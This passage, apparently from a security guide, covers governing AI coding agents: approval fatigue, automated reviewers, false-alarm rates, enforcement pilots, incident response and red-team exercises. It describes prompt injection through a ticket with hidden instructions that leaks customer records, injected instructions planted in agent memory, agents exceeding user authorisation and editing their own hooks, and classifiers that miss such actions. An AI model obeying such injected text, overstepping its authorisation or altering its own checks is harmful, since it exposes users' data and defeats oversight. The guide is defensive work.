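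*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 203 surveyed developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. For reading secrets and other sensitive files, the share was 21 percent. Among careful code reviewers, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, the share was 70 percent, compared with 43 percent of the others. This gap remained after accounting for how much people used agents. Warning developers about past incidents is therefore unlikely to be enough to ensure close review.

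*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 practitioners. About 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved them by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care in such surveys.

Something similar may happen in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed code changes. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in earlier reviews to 36.8 percent in later ones, and they wrote fewer comments. The agents' code may have improved in the meantime, which would justify some of the increase.

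### Alternatives to more prompts

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often, which a sandbox makes possible. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have needed a prompt.

OpenAI sent those 720 to a second agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of the main kinds of prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues warn that red-team tests misled the reviewer in some cases, and that it never examines actions inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier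 test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. It usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. An automated reviewer can handle routine questions, but firm prohibitions still need fixed rules.

Another option is to ask users to approve a whole plan, one of the designs that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Their reasons may be unrelated to security, but they are evidently reading the plans.

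Approval prompts can also explain more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers a mix of safe and unsafe requests. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests. This fell to 32.5 percent when the prompt showed the user's original restrictions and the history of the files involved. It fell to 24.2 percent when the prompt combined those facts into a statement of the consequence, though this further drop could be due to chance. The median decision with that last version took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. A team could use it for a few important decisions a day, but not for every shell command.

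Standing rules help only if people use them to decide in advance what to allow or block. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who could write their own rules set 114 of 140 to "ask". They then approved most of the actions that exceeded their requests, and blocked fewer of them than people who reviewed every action individually.

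The "ask" class should therefore be small. It suits decisions that depend on information the developer has and the control lacks, such as whether today is the right day to deploy. Asking doesn't work for a job that runs unattended overnight. In that case, Claude Code's manual mode denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or hook allows it, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

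Before enforcing a rule, the team needs to know how often it would be wrong. Suppose 500 developers each run 20 agent sessions a day, which makes 10,000 sessions. Tether wrongly stopped 2.3 percent of harmless sessions on one benchmark and 5 percent on another. At those rates:

- 10,000 × 0.023 = 230 sessions wrongly stopped each day
- 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 sessions wrongly stopped each day

Each developer would lose a session about every two days at the lower rate and every day at the higher one. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each alarm, 230 alarms a day would take about 38 hours of work, or nearly five full-time analysts, and 500 would take more than ten analysts.

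This assumes that benchmark rates carry over to daily work, where a session may be much longer or shorter than a benchmark task.

Real attacks would also be hard to find among the alarms. If 10 of the 10,000 sessions contained an attack and the control caught them all, the lower rate would still produce about 240 alarms, of which 4 percent would be real.

Error rates look smaller when measured per action than per session. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. At that rate, the company's 10,000 sessions a day would produce about 2,000 wrong refusals if each session had 50 tool calls. In Claude Code, however, the agent normally has to retry only once after a refusal, while the developer loses the whole task when a session is stopped. The team should therefore compare controls by the work they interrupt as well as by their error rates.

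Observe-only mode lets the company measure its own rate of wrong refusals. Someone should judge whether each refusal that would have occurred was right, wrong or unclear. If a rule produces no wrong refusals in *n* independent sessions, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. A pilot with 25 developers over ten working days would give 5,000 sessions, so finding no wrong refusals would put the rate below 0.06 percent. That could still mean up to 6 wrong refusals a day across the company, or more if the pilot teams' work isn't typical.

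### Moving to enforcement

The team should first enforce the rules that were nearly always right in the pilot and that protect against serious harm. The bans on changing the agent's own hooks and on using unlisted MCP servers are good candidates. The ban on reading credentials is another, once the team has dealt with the tests that need to log in.

In the invented session, the team would have seen from decisions d2 and d6 that the billing test reads the credentials file on every run. It could then have found out why and, if the test really needed to log in, moved that login to the credential proxy before enforcing the ban. The company remains exposed while it only observes, so it should take production keys off laptops without waiting for the pilot to end.

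Every rule will need exceptions. Each exception should have an owner, a reason, the narrowest scope that works and an end date, and someone other than the requester should approve it. For the billing test, a reasonable exception would let that project contact the cloud provider's login service for 30 days. An exception for all Node programs would undo the rule. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue, so a harness shouldn't turn them into a permanent rule.

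The team also has to answer requests for exceptions quickly. Trębacz and colleagues describe frustrated users who switch to a mode without restrictions or write themselves very broad rules. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. Administrators can disable such modes, but a developer who waits a week for an exception may move to an agent the company doesn't know about.

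### Handling alerts and bad sessions

Each alert should say whether the action went ahead, because during the rollout the most urgent alert may come from a rule that isn't yet enforcing, as in decision d2. The team should also group alerts by rule and script, because 40 developers running the same test will otherwise trigger 40 copies of the same alert.

Suppose the analyst concludes that `scripts/setup.js` has stolen the key. The response has four parts:

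1. Stop the session. The team should cut the laptop off from the network and end the agent's whole process tree. It should leave the laptop on, because a restart erases evidence in memory.
2. Revoke the credentials. This covers every key the session could have read, even if nobody has proved that it left the laptop. The cloud provider's logs may show whether anyone has used the key since 10:02:21.
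3. Preserve the record. The team should copy the local logs, the script and the settings in force, export the transcript from the AI platform, and suspend automatic deletion for that session. The company should already have settled retention and staff privacy.
4. Clean up. Thakker warns that an attacker may have had the agent write an instruction into its memory or a shared configuration file, where the next session would pick it up. The team therefore has to check everything the agent could write to, and search other sessions for the same script.

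One person should revoke the key while another stops the agent. Revoking the key matters more, because it has probably left the laptop by the time an analyst reads the alert.

### Testing the controls

A team can safely test both enforcement and logging with a fake credentials file and a server of its own that isn't on the permitted list. A test script tries to open the file and then contact the server. The kernel should block the file access, the proxy should block the connection, and both refusals should reach the SIEM with the right session identifier. The team should run the script on every operating system its developers use, because a setting that protects a Mac may not protect a Windows laptop.

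Thakker suggests that a company's red team assume a prompt injection will eventually succeed, then measure how far the manipulated agent gets, which controls hold and how long it takes anyone to notice.

He also recommends a discussion exercise about an incident that is hard to notice. The most expensive case he saw this year was discovered through the bill, after agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud services in 36 hours. In his exercise, an AI support agent reads a ticket with hidden instructions and leaks a few customer records at a time over a week. The organiser reveals a customer's complaint, then an odd pattern in the logs, then the ticket. After each one, participants have to say whether they can tie the activity to one agent, whether they can stop it without shutting down customer support, and who makes that decision.

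Security teams should automate tests for known weaknesses, such as an agent reading its own credentials or editing its own configuration. Thakker recommends repeating the tests whenever someone adds a tool or connector, because each addition changes what a manipulated agent can reach.
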